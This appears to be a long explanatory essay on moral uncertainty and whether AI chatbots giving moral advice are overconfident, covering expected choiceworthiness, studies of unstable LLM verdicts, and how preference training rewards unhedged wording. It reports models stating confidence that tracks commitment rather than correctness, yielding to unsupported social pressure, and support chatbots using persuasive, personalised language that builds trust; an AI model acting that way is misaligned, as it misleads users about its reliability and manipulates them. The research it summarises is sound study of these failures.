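A poll of how many people approve of the move doesn't measure how much is at stake if they are mistaken. Maximising expected moral value, philosophers' default proposal, does take the stakes into account. MacAskill and colleagues, who defend it, call each option's credence-weighted sum its expected choiceworthiness, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

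Say that an advisor, having heard Maria's account, has 0.6 credence in the view that her promise still binds her and 0.4 in the view that her father's illness has released her. Moving him scores −10 on the first view and +20 on the second. Keeping him at home scores 0 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of moving him is

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = −6 + 8 = +2.

The move is probably wrong, but it has the better expected outcome because Maria stands to do more good if it is right than harm if it is wrong. An advisor in this position should recommend moving him while being only 40% confident that doing so is right. A single confidence figure attached to the recommendation would hide either that the move is probably wrong or that it is still worth recommending.

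A simpler rule, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory one finds most likely. Here that reverses the verdict and favours keeping him at home. But the rule's verdict depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the advisor notices that the view on which the promise binds comes in two versions. In one, only her father could release her, and in the other, her brother could do it on his behalf. The advisor gives each version a credence of 0.3, and moving him still scores −10 on both. The most likely single theory is now the one on which she is free, at 0.4, so the rule favours moving him, although nothing about Maria's situation has changed.

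The rule called My Favourite Option is to choose whichever option is most likely to be right. It avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on how one divides up the theories, but it still doesn't account for the stakes.

| Rule | Binding 0.6, released 0.4 | Binding view split into 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest theory | Keep him at home | Move him |
| Choose the option most likely to be right | Keep him at home | Keep him at home |
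| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Move him | Move him |

MacAskill and colleagues think it is reckless to ignore the stakes when in moral doubt, just as it would be reckless for a doctor to prescribe a drug without considering how bad its effects would be if her diagnosis were wrong. They see no good reason to treat moral doubt differently from factual doubt, and point out that people often can't tell which kind they have. Someone may wonder whether a chicken counts as a person without knowing whether she is unsure about the chicken's mind or about what being a person requires. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

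Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises another problem for the rule, which he once defended. In his example, someone is evenly divided between two theories but knows that a new argument will soon shift their confidence to, say, 60–40 in favour of one of them. They will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory they now favour and 1 on the other. If they follow their favourite theory, they will take the risk, whichever theory that turns out to be.

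If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it. The risky plan is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, less than the 4 the person could have had for certain. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. So the person can see in advance that the plan is worse according to both theories they take seriously. Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option has the same flaw.

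### Putting rival theories on one scale

Maria's score of +2 is valid only if the −10 and the +20 are in the same units. If the second view's +20 were worth +10 on the first view's scale, the sum would be −6 + 4 = −2, and she should keep her father at home. The verdict changes at +15. Gustafsson compares this problem to converting currencies without an exchange rate. Moral theories typically don't provide one, and a person can partly believe two of them without being committed to a particular rate.

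Maximising expected value handles his example well but requires comparisons that he finds arbitrary. However, the rules he examines that avoid those comparisons all share the flaw he found in My Favourite Theory.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy. When two moral views differ on a single issue, it is natural to assume that everything else matters equally on both. Maria's case can be described this way. Suppose the relief to her and her children is worth +20 on either view. If the promise doesn't bind her, nothing counts against breaking it, and the total is +20. If it does bind her, breaking it adds −30, and the total is −10. The relief then serves as the common unit. The advisor still has to judge how bad breaking the promise would be compared with the good it would do the children, but friends often discuss such questions.

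This doesn't help with theories that have little in common. For those, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling each theory's scores so that they have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. Applied to Maria's two options alone, this would make the stakes equal on both views, so the more probable view would determine the choice. Gustafsson's objection applies to this method too. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins would instead set an option's value by how much one desires it on the supposition that a given theory is true. That seems promising for advice, provided the desires are Maria's, not the chatbot's.

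Extreme theories cause a further problem. If an advisor has even 1% credence in a view on which breaking a promise is infinitely wrong, that view will outweigh all the others. MacAskill and colleagues observe that tiny chances of infinitely good or bad outcomes have the same effect, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution to either problem.

The more basic limitation for calibration is that expected choiceworthiness takes the advisor's credences as given. It can show whether a recommendation fits the advisor's doubts, but not whether the advisor has the right amount of doubt. An advisor that was 99% sure the promise bound her could do the arithmetic perfectly and tell her to keep her father at home, even if it should have been much less sure.

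### Surviving rewording and new arguments

In a footnote, MacAskill and colleagues suggest a rough test for moral overconfidence, which is whether people change their minds. Someone who claims to be 99% confident in utilitarianism but supports egalitarianism a year later was probably too sure. A tester can check a chatbot immediately by rephrasing Maria's question, telling her story in a different order, or presenting the best argument for the other side, and seeing whether its verdict changes.

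The order in which she mentions her children and her father has no bearing on what she should do, so if changing it reverses the advisor's verdict in three versions out of ten, the advisor should not be 95% confident. Irrelevant factors can sway people too. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews experiments on factors such as the order of dilemmas or a passing feeling of disgust, and finds some evidence that they influence moral judgments, though not strong evidence. A change of wording can also affect how severe a judgment is without affecting the values behind it. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that language models ranked moral priorities in much the same order across language conditions but applied them more leniently in Chinese.

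The tester has to decide which changes are irrelevant, which can itself be a moral question. Replacing "my salary" with "the money that feeds my children" might count as a rewording or as a new fact.

New arguments are different, because a good one ought to change an advisor's mind to some extent. The change is suspicious only if it is predictable. The person in Gustafsson's example is at 50% and expects to move to 60% or 40% with equal probability, so the average they expect is still 50%. Reasonable confidence always has this property. If an advisor tends to start at 95% on cases like Maria's and falls to 75% on average after hearing the best opposing arguments, it should have started lower, and we can tell this without knowing the right answer to any of them. But the arguments must be good, because a chatbot that gives way whenever a user objects would show the same drop without having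 learned anything.

A stable view can still be wrong. Some defenders of slavery held consistent views through a great deal of argument. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish a judgment's certainty from its robustness, which is how well it holds up under new information and reflection. Someone who adopts the strong opinions of whichever newspaper she read last is certain, but her views aren't robust. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that insects have rights may learn much more about the subject and find it just as unlikely. Doubt can also be robust, and an advisor that arrives at 60% in all ten versions of Maria's story has passed the test.

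The objection shows that passing the test for stability doesn't justify an advisor's confidence, but failing it is still good evidence that the advisor is too confident. Lawyers similarly doubt a witness who changes her story, without assuming that a consistent witness is right. Instability is also easier to measure than anything else discussed here.

### Three places to look for a model's confidence

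Anyone testing calibration has to specify which kind of confidence they are testing. Verdict consistency is how often a model gives the same verdict when asked the same question repeatedly. Its internal probability is the weight it assigns to each possible answer as it generates text. Its stated confidence is the degree of certainty expressed in its output, in words or numbers.

A model's internal probabilities, the answers it gives, and its stated confidence can differ widely. Suppose its internal probabilities are 70% for "move him" and 30% for "keep him at home". If its developer has set it to always produce the most likely answer, it will recommend that Maria move her father every time, and someone who looked only at those answers could easily conclude that it had no doubts. If it picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will recommend the move about seven times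 out of ten. In either case, its stated confidence could be 95%, because that figure is also generated text and need not match the 70%.

Internal probabilities also need careful interpretation. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared them with the share of people choosing each option and found that models whose choices matched people's more often weren't necessarily better calibrated. Some models' indecision seemed to come from randomness in how they answer rather than from ambiguity in the dilemma.

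*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares one model's repeated answers about transplant decisions with the answers of many different people, but this comparison is also debatable. A single person would probably give the same answer ten times in a row, and nobody would call that overconfidence. This is a fair defence of a model that is one advisor among many, but it is less convincing when the same model advises millions of people, who would otherwise have heard different views from friends and family.

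Maria will usually ask once and can't see inside the model, so she can judge its confidence only from what it says. The model's consistency and internal probabilities matter to her mainly as evidence about whether to believe the confidence it states.

### What is moral doubt about?

For a moral realist, who thinks that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes, moral doubt is like any other doubt about a fact. MacAskill and colleagues compare it to doubt about mathematics. The thousandth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably give a probability of 10% to its being a 7, and pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. In the same way, someone can give a probability of 60% to the claim that Maria's promise binds her, without thinking that it binds her on six days out of ten.

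Anti-realists need another account. Some, called non-cognitivists, hold that moral judgments express something like desires instead of beliefs. Desires vary in strength, but moral judgments vary both in how sure a person is and in how much she thinks is at stake, and a single scale of strength can't represent both. Maria may be unsure that her promise binds her but think that it matters enormously if it does. She may also be quite sure that she owes her brother a phone call, which hardly matters.

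The philosopher James Lenman offers one solution, which is that to wonder whether an act is wrong is to wonder whether an improved version of oneself would disapprove of it. Maria's certainty is then how strongly she believes this better self would disapprove, and the importance of the matter is how strongly that self would disapprove. MacAskill and colleagues think non-cognitivists will find it surprisingly difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to explain moral doubt. Still, Lenman's account seems closer than realism to the views of most of Theisen's participants, who took moral doubt to be about their own values or their culture's.

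These disagreements affect which test of calibration makes sense. To a realist, popular opinion and stability are only evidence of moral truth, and both can mislead. If moral truth depends on a culture's values, the spread of informed judgment within that culture is close to the standard for checking an advisor's confidence. On Lenman's account, a view that would survive every improvement in Maria's information and thinking is more or less the right one for her, so stable mistakes are much less of a worry. An advisor doesn't have to resolve these disagreements before giving advice. Whatever moral doubt turns out to be, 95% confidence is too high if reordering a sentence or hearing one good argument would undo it.

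### Questions that warrant no doubt

Some moral questions aren't in doubt on any of these tests. If Maria asked whether she could hit her father to stop him wandering, or whether her brother could empty their father's bank account for himself, the answer would be no. Informed people almost all agree about such cases, the answer is the same under every moral theory worth taking seriously, and rewording the question doesn't change it. MacAskill and colleagues, who think most people should be less sure of their moral views, accept that high confidence is reasonable where agreement is this wide, such as on whether it is wrong to kill an innocent person when nothing else is at stake.

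Principles that are beyond doubt are harder to list. Theisen notes that people generally know it is right to keep promises, treat others with respect and help those in need, but are less sure when these duties conflict. "Keep your promises" is sound advice in most homes, but it may not be in Maria's. An advisor should therefore judge how much doubt each case deserves instead of sorting topics into safe and sensitive.

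Even the clearest cases may not deserve a probability of exactly 100%. MacAskill and colleagues refuse to assign zero probability even to theories they firmly reject because, on the standard understanding, no evidence could then change their minds. But a doubt this small isn't worth voicing. Telling Maria "It's probably wrong to hit him" would wrongly suggest that there was something to discuss.

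An advisor can also be sure of a recommendation while unsure which moral theory is right. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally, and doubts that animal welfare matters morally. She should still order the risotto, which is better if animals matter and no worse if they don't. Maria could ask her father, on one of his good days, what he would want now. If the promise binds her, he may release her from it, and if it doesn't, asking does no harm as long as the question doesn't distress him. A chatbot can recommend this without hedging, even if it is only 60% sure about the promise.

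## Do current models sound surer about ethics than they should?

When researchers make a language model choose a side in a moral dilemma, it usually chooses the same side almost every time, even if the dilemma divides people. This looks like false moral confidence, meaning more certainty about a moral verdict than the reasons for it support. But most of these studies measure how consistent the verdicts are, and a model can give the same answer 60 times without claiming to be certain. There is much less research on how sure models say they are when someone asks for advice. The newest models in the studies date from late 2025, and companies have since released newer ones, so today's chatbots may behave differently.

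### Choosing who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compares how people and models choose between two patients when only one kidney is available. The researchers reused 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human choices. Each patient's profile lists age, alcoholic drinks per day and number of dependents. The patients differ in only one of these respects in nine pairs, and in at least two in the other five. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times.

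About 17.3% of people's answers favoured the less popular patient. The eight models departed from their own usual choice much less often, from 0.2% of answers for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest of them, did so in 3.6%. The experiment therefore measures how consistent each model's verdicts are and compares this with the spread of human opinion.

Some of that 17.3% was probably carelessness, which nobody would want a model to copy. A better test used pairs that an earlier study had designed to divide people. When one patient was better off in every respect that mattered, over 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. That agreement was a poor guide to the contested pairs, where most models often favoured the patient most people had rejected, and did so reliably. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and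 the hours the patient could work afterwards, while people cared more about how long the patient had waited.

A further experiment suggests why models rarely waver. Each patient was young or old, a light or heavy drinker, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants mostly put age first, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. No case is close for a model that always lets the same consideration decide. A model that always put promises first would firmly tell Maria to keep her father at home, however badly her children were sleeping.

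The researchers added a third option, flipping a coin, in case the models were uncertain but had no way to express it. People chose the coin at a fairly even rate across the pairs of patients, but the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

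However, choosing the coin is an imperfect measure of doubt, because someone can be quite certain that two patients have equal claims and that a lottery is the only fair way to decide. People chose the coin about equally often for most pairs, which fits this explanation, since doubt should be more common when the choice is close.

The researchers also tried to train four open models to express indecision. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples, using choices from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The models trained on 30 of each person's choices and then predicted the other ten. When a coin flip was an option, their accuracy rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. None of the models had chosen the coin before this training, and afterwards they chose it often. But in more than 60% of the cases where they chose it, the person had picked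 a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

The researchers conclude that the models learned to hesitate more often without learning which cases call for it. That conclusion may be a little harsh. Suppose people chose the coin for 30% of pairs, and nothing about a pair indicated who would choose it. Even if a model chose the coin at exactly that rate, the person would have picked a patient in 70% of the pairs where the model chose the coin, and the model would miss 70% of the person's coin flips. The reported figures are close to these, so they may partly reflect how unpredictable people are. Still, a chatbot that learned only how often to hesitate would be of little use to Maria, because she couldn't tell from its doubt which of her questions was hard.

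### Counting the close calls

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* also compares models' answers with the spread of human opinion, using dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. The researchers put each dilemma to a model 60 times, using three wordings and both orders of the options, and recorded how often it chose to break the rule.

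They then calculated a figure called boundary mass, which is the proportion of dilemmas on which a model is close to evenly split. If *p* is the share of answers that break the rule, then

boundary mass = (number of dilemmas where *p* is within 0.2 of 0.5) ÷ (number of dilemmas).

If a model chose to kill the gang leader in 27 of 60 answers, *p* would be 0.45 and the dilemma would count as a close call. At 57 of 60, *p* would be 0.95 and it wouldn't count.

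For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas. The researchers treated them as a single respondent, so *p* was the share of people who would break the rule. Their boundary mass was 0.6, meaning they split fairly evenly on 12 of the 20. The figure was at most 0.2, or four dilemmas, for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models and OpenAI's GPT models, including GPT-5.1. Each of these models therefore gave lopsided answers to at least eight dilemmas that divided people.

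A lopsided answer could be justified if it reflected a consideration that half the people had missed. Some of the surer models did match people more often. Counting "divided" as a possible result, GPT-4o mini matched the human result on 13 of the 20 dilemmas and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten, compared with nine for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and less decisive model. But GPT-5.1 also matched on only nine. The best reason to call the surer models' consistency overconfidence is the cross-entropy the study reports, a score that rises when a model gives little probability to an option many people chose. It was 0.76 for Claude 3 Haiku and between 1.7 and 3.4 for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models.

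Three older models came close to the human boundary mass. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.5, and Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.5 and 0.65. The researchers think Claude 3 Haiku mirrored human hesitation but suspect that the other two were answering partly at random, because they matched the human result on only six or seven dilemmas. This is rather weak evidence for the distinction, since Claude 3 Haiku matched only two more than Mistral. Llama 2 also refused unusually often. If a model gave no usable answer to one wording of a dilemma, the researchers recorded that wording as 0.5, which would make refusal look like perfect indecision.

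Boundary mass counts close calls whether or not they fall on the dilemmas that divided people, so a model could score 0.6 with close calls on a different set of 12 dilemmas. The human figure is also rough. Most participants were Europeans under 35, and the instructions told them to go with their gut feeling, which may have produced more disagreement than careful thought would. The models answered without reasoning first, but letting GPT-5.1 reason hardly changed its answers.

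### Verdicts that depend on the telling

A model's maker could dismiss both comparisons because people can disagree for bad reasons, but inconsistency in the model's own judgments is harder to dismiss. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote each post in several ways. Some versions had small edits that removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail. Others retold the conflict in the third person, or in plain first-person prose without the forum's jargon. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

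Four models then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, both or neither. They could also decline to give a verdict. The table shows how often each model's verdict varied when it judged the original post three times, and how often a rewritten post changed its usual verdict.

| Model | Varied on the original post | Changed after a small edit | Changed after a retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
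| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

Small edits changed verdicts about as often as chance would, but retellings changed them much more. These figures limit how confident the models should be, even if we don't know the right answers. Suppose GPT-4.1 judges 100 dilemmas, each told in two ways, and its two verdicts conflict on 17 of them. At least one verdict in each conflicting pair is wrong, so at least 17 of the 200 verdicts (8.5%) are wrong, and the model's average confidence shouldn't exceed about 91%. For Qwen 2.5 the limit is about 85%. The true limits are lower, because a model can also be wrong in both tellings.

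Models should also express more doubt about some verdicts than others. Across all the rewritten versions, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. Models also changed their verdicts more on dilemmas they had already answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly. Developers could therefore use repeated asking to find out in advance which questions call for a hedge.

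One post came from a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure, and she felt judged. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. Claude 3.7 now called him "paternalistic". The new sentence may reveal something about his attitude, but it didn't change how he had treated his girlfriend.

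Some of the verdict changes after retellings may come from the instructions to the models rather than the story, because the instructions were also changed to suit each telling. On the original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. This doesn't make the verdicts any more reliable, because how a company arranges its hidden instructions has no bearing on whether Maria's promise binds her.

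Text unrelated to a dilemma can also influence a model. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short scenes, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. They measured the internal probability that GPT-4.1 and three small open models gave to each option. In ambiguous dilemmas, the scenes shifted this probability by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

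The effect also appeared in dilemmas with a clearly right answer, where unpleasant scenes lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B gave to that answer by 30 points. But across the models, unpleasant scenes lowered it by at most nine points more than neutral ones did, so most of that drop seems to come from adding irrelevant text of any kind. Llama 3.2 3B is also far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots. GPT-4.1's shift of at least ten points on ambiguous dilemmas is more worrying, because people who ask for advice often include a lot of irrelevant detail.

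### Firm each time, different the next

GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of the original posts, yet a retelling changed its verdict 17% of the time. These results are compatible because repeating a question doesn't test whether a different telling would change the answer. Suppose a model gives "move him" an internal probability of 97% when Maria starts her story with her sleepless children, but gives "keep him at home" 97% when she starts with her father's fear of care homes. Asked ten times in either form, it will probably give the same answer every time, and neither version would count as a close call in the boundary-mass calculation. The model's uncertainty shows up only when the two versions are compared, so someone who tells the story once won't see it.

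In one dilemma from the context-sensitivity study, someone must decide whether to ban a controversial social media user to prevent harm. After the researchers added a description of victims' "sleepless nights and anxiety", some GPT and Claude models switched completely from one option to the other. The detail is morally relevant, so changing the verdict may have been reasonable. But going from one firm answer to the opposite one is odd if the considerations on the two sides were ever close.

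A model that sounds firm every time but changes its answer depending on how the story is told is worse for a user than a model with only one of those faults. It could confidently tell Maria to move her father and just as confidently tell her brother, who would tell the story differently, to keep him at home. Asking again would only make each of them surer, and neither would think to question how their way of telling the story had decided the answer. Maria would notice open wavering as soon as she asked twice, and a stubborn but consistent model would at least give her and her brother the same answer, so they could argue about its reasons.

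A user is unlikely to be able to tell from a model's wording that its verdict is unstable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted confident words such as "clearly" and hedges such as "perhaps" in the models' explanations. Third-person retellings changed more verdicts than any other rewriting, yet the models' explanations sounded slightly more confident for these retellings than for the original versions. The difference was less than one word in a thousand, but a well-calibrated advisor would have hedged more where its verdicts were less stable.

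Extra reasoning didn't make verdicts stable either. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when given different instructions. Rechecking a conclusion was a sign that the question was hard, but it didn't settle the answer. The three models whose reasoning was visible often rechecked their conclusions on the same dilemmas, and their verdicts were least stable on those.

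Asking a second chatbot might reveal moral disagreement, depending on the question. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to people and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The models agreed with one another 91% of the time, slightly more than the human annotators did (88%), and chose more similar reasons for judging an act wrong. On questions like these, a second model will usually give the same answer as the first. On the messier Reddit dilemmas, any two of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models agreed only 71% of the time on average, so a second chatbot would sometimes reveal a disagreement that the first one's answer didn't show.

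### Giving way to pressure

Maria may also mention what other people think. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models, up to GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, respond to such claims. The models answered 2,000 moral and 1,000 factual questions, each with two options. They then saw the questions again with a note that gave no reasons but said, for example, that leading experts or an overwhelming majority favoured one option.

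On factual questions, the strongest notes made models abandon 31.8% of their correct answers and correct 40.2% of their wrong ones. On moral questions, the rates were nearly equal, at 37.1% and 36.8%. Kim and Flanigan divided each model's rate of correcting wrong answers by its rate of abandoning correct ones. A ratio of 1 means the model yields equally to good and bad pressure. The average ratio was 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morality. They call this "directional blindness", meaning that on moral questions, models seem unable to distinguish pressure that improves their answers from pressure that makes them worse.

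The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because, before seeing any note, the models gave the answer marked as correct on only 50.3% of the moral questions, about the rate expected by chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the answer key, which ones count as right is arbitrary, and the two rates will be about equal however the model handles pressure.

The low score in Kim and Flanigan's test is suspicious. Machidon and colleagues also drew their questions from the ETHICS benchmark, and their three leading models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of them. Even Gemma 12B, a fairly small open model, matched it on 79%. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Machidon and colleagues chose clear questions and collected new human answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest a problem with Kim and Flanigan's questions or answer key.

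The amount of yielding is harder to explain away. A note containing no argument reversed more than a third of moral verdicts. Even confident answers were often reversed. In the models whose internal probabilities were available, misleading notes reversed 41% of the moral answers that had been given more than 90% probability and that the benchmark marked as correct, compared with 19% for factual answers. When the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, they yielded on about half of the moral questions. Telling them to judge independently cut this to about one in six, but they then resisted good pressure as well as bad. If Maria mentions that everyone in her carers' group would keep him at home, a chatbot like this could repeat the group's opinion to her as though it were an independent judgment.

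### What "90% sure" reports

Maria could ask the chatbot how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined what a model's stated confidence means on factual questions. Models including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a user or say "I don't know".

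Stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from a model that doesn't reason before answering, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 51% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the rating scale. Guessing would give 50%. Internal probabilities did better, at 62% to 80%.

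The comparison with internal probabilities needs some caution. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that changing the text before an answer shifted the answer's internal probability enough to reverse which kind of confidence was better calibrated in eight of 20 tests. Kumaran's main result concerns what stated confidence predicts, so it doesn't depend on this comparison.

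Researchers can't repeat Kumaran's full test on questions like Maria's, which have no answer key. But if the finding carries over, "90% sure" would mostly mean that the chatbot would stick to its verdict if she asked again right away. The same chatbot could still give her brother the opposite verdict, also with 90% confidence.

### How models talk when nobody asks for a verdict

Most of these experiments made the model choose from a list, unlike ordinary conversation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the story, with no instructions, 21% of the replies to original posts contained no verdict. In the larger sample, which included rewritten posts, the share of replies blaming the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. The replies mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts. Human reviewers often disagreed about the exact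 category but agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator.

Forced choices probably exaggerate how readily chatbots pass judgment in everyday use, but chatbots that hold back judgment don't necessarily express doubt. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who regularly used chatbots for emotional support, using diaries, interviews and 75 chat transcripts. The chatbots' language was consistently personalised, positive and persuasive, which seemed to help build users' trust and discourage them from remembering that they were talking to a machine.

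The participants were mostly young people in Britain, and the researchers didn't measure how often the chatbots hedged. But a reply can sound sure without giving a verdict. If a chatbot warmly tells Maria that she is a devoted daughter and suggests ways to cope with the nights, she may well take this as advice to keep her father at home.

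## Does training push models toward false moral confidence?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text written by people on both sides of most moral questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Because finished assistants give such uniform verdicts, post-training is an obvious possible cause of false moral confidence. On factual questions, comparisons of the same model before and after post-training mostly find that it makes models too sure. In the few comparisons on moral questions, post-training made some models firmer and others more evasive, depending on what developers rewarded or gave them to imitate.

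### How ratings change a model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe one standard version, which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other.
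3. The assistant answers many questions, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the assistant moves away from how it answered at the start.

The penalty stops the assistant from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Its strength is a number called beta (β). If training fully succeeds, the assistant ends up with

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β),

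where ∝ means "is proportional to", because the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. When β is small the penalty is weak, and a slight difference in reward can change the probabilities enormously. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model but aims at the same optimum.

Suppose raters compare two answers to Maria that differ only in their verdict, and 60% prefer "move him" to "keep him at home". The usual reward model sets the gap between the two scores to the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405. Suppose also that the assistant initially recommends "move him" 60% of the time and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of "move him" by exp(0.405 ÷ 0.1), or about 58. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 86 to 1, so the assistant now recommends moving him about 99% of the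 time.

The raters are still split 60/40, but the model almost always gives the majority's answer because training maximizes the score and isn't designed to reproduce their disagreement.

Now suppose two answers give the same verdict and differ only in wording. The firm answer's reward is one point higher than the hedged one's, the gap a reward model would learn if about 73% of raters preferred firm answers. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of firm wording by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4. If 40% of the assistant's answers were firm before training, about 83% are firm afterwards.

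The split over verdicts changes how consistently the assistant gives the same verdict, while the preference for firm wording changes how confident it sounds. An assistant could recommend moving him 99% of the time but hedge every answer, or split its verdicts 60/40 and always sound firm. These numbers are illustrative, and real training may stop well short of the optimum.

### Raters dislike hedges more than they like certainty

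Some evidence suggests that real ratings favour unhedged wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) compared how a reward model scored plain statements, statements with words that strengthen a claim, and statements with hedges. On the model's own scale, plain statements averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings, annotators chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text, so they were put off by hedges rather than drawn to certainty as such.

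Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained on ratings used more strengtheners than hedges, while pretrained and instruction-tuned versions did the opposite. This suggests that preference training caused the shift toward strengtheners.

*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay, argues that raters reward confidence and penalise restraint, so models learn to produce whatever looks like knowledge. The ratings that Zhou and colleagues examined are better evidence that raters penalise restraint than that they reward confidence. The pressure they found would remove the "probably" from "you should probably move him", but wouldn't add "certainly". Removing "probably" would still be a problem if van Elswyk is right that a plain statement signals knowledge.

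*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence scores by attaching a high or a low score to the same answer. The models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, even when raters had rejected the answer. Without the scores, the same models could tell better answers from worse ones.

Both studies are old for this field, and neither was about moral advice. Raters may also object to some kinds of doubt more than others. Gaertig and Simmons found that people marked down advisors who said they were "not sure" but not those who gave a range or a probability. A company that treated all of these as hedges could train its models to avoid even the kinds that people accept.

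### Confidence on factual questions

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared post-trained models with their own pretrained versions on multiple-choice questions, tracing how each version's preferred answer developed through the network's layers. When both versions chose the same answer, they reached it in much the same way, but the post-trained version was more confident. When they chose different answers, their processing diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

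The rise in confidence without a change of answer resembles the first worked example, where training made the favoured answer more dominant without adding any reason to favour it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 11 percentage points for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, 17 for Qwen2.5 14B and 24 for Gemma 3 27B.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also found that instruction tuning made models more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. A model's explanations for its answers also became more alike, so asking it again provided less independent evidence. If the same happens with moral questions, Maria could ask five times and learn little more than she did the first time.

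Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, see a general trade-off between making a model helpful and keeping it calibrated. A pretrained model's probabilities often reflect real uncertainty about what comes next, and training it towards a single highly rated response damages that calibration. The researchers cite work in which each stage of post-training made a model's output less varied, and a study in which models answered survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation, which they describe as "hallucinating a consensus where none exists".

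However, most of this evidence concerns internal probabilities, which users never see. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, cite earlier research in which the confidence stated by models trained on human ratings was often better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

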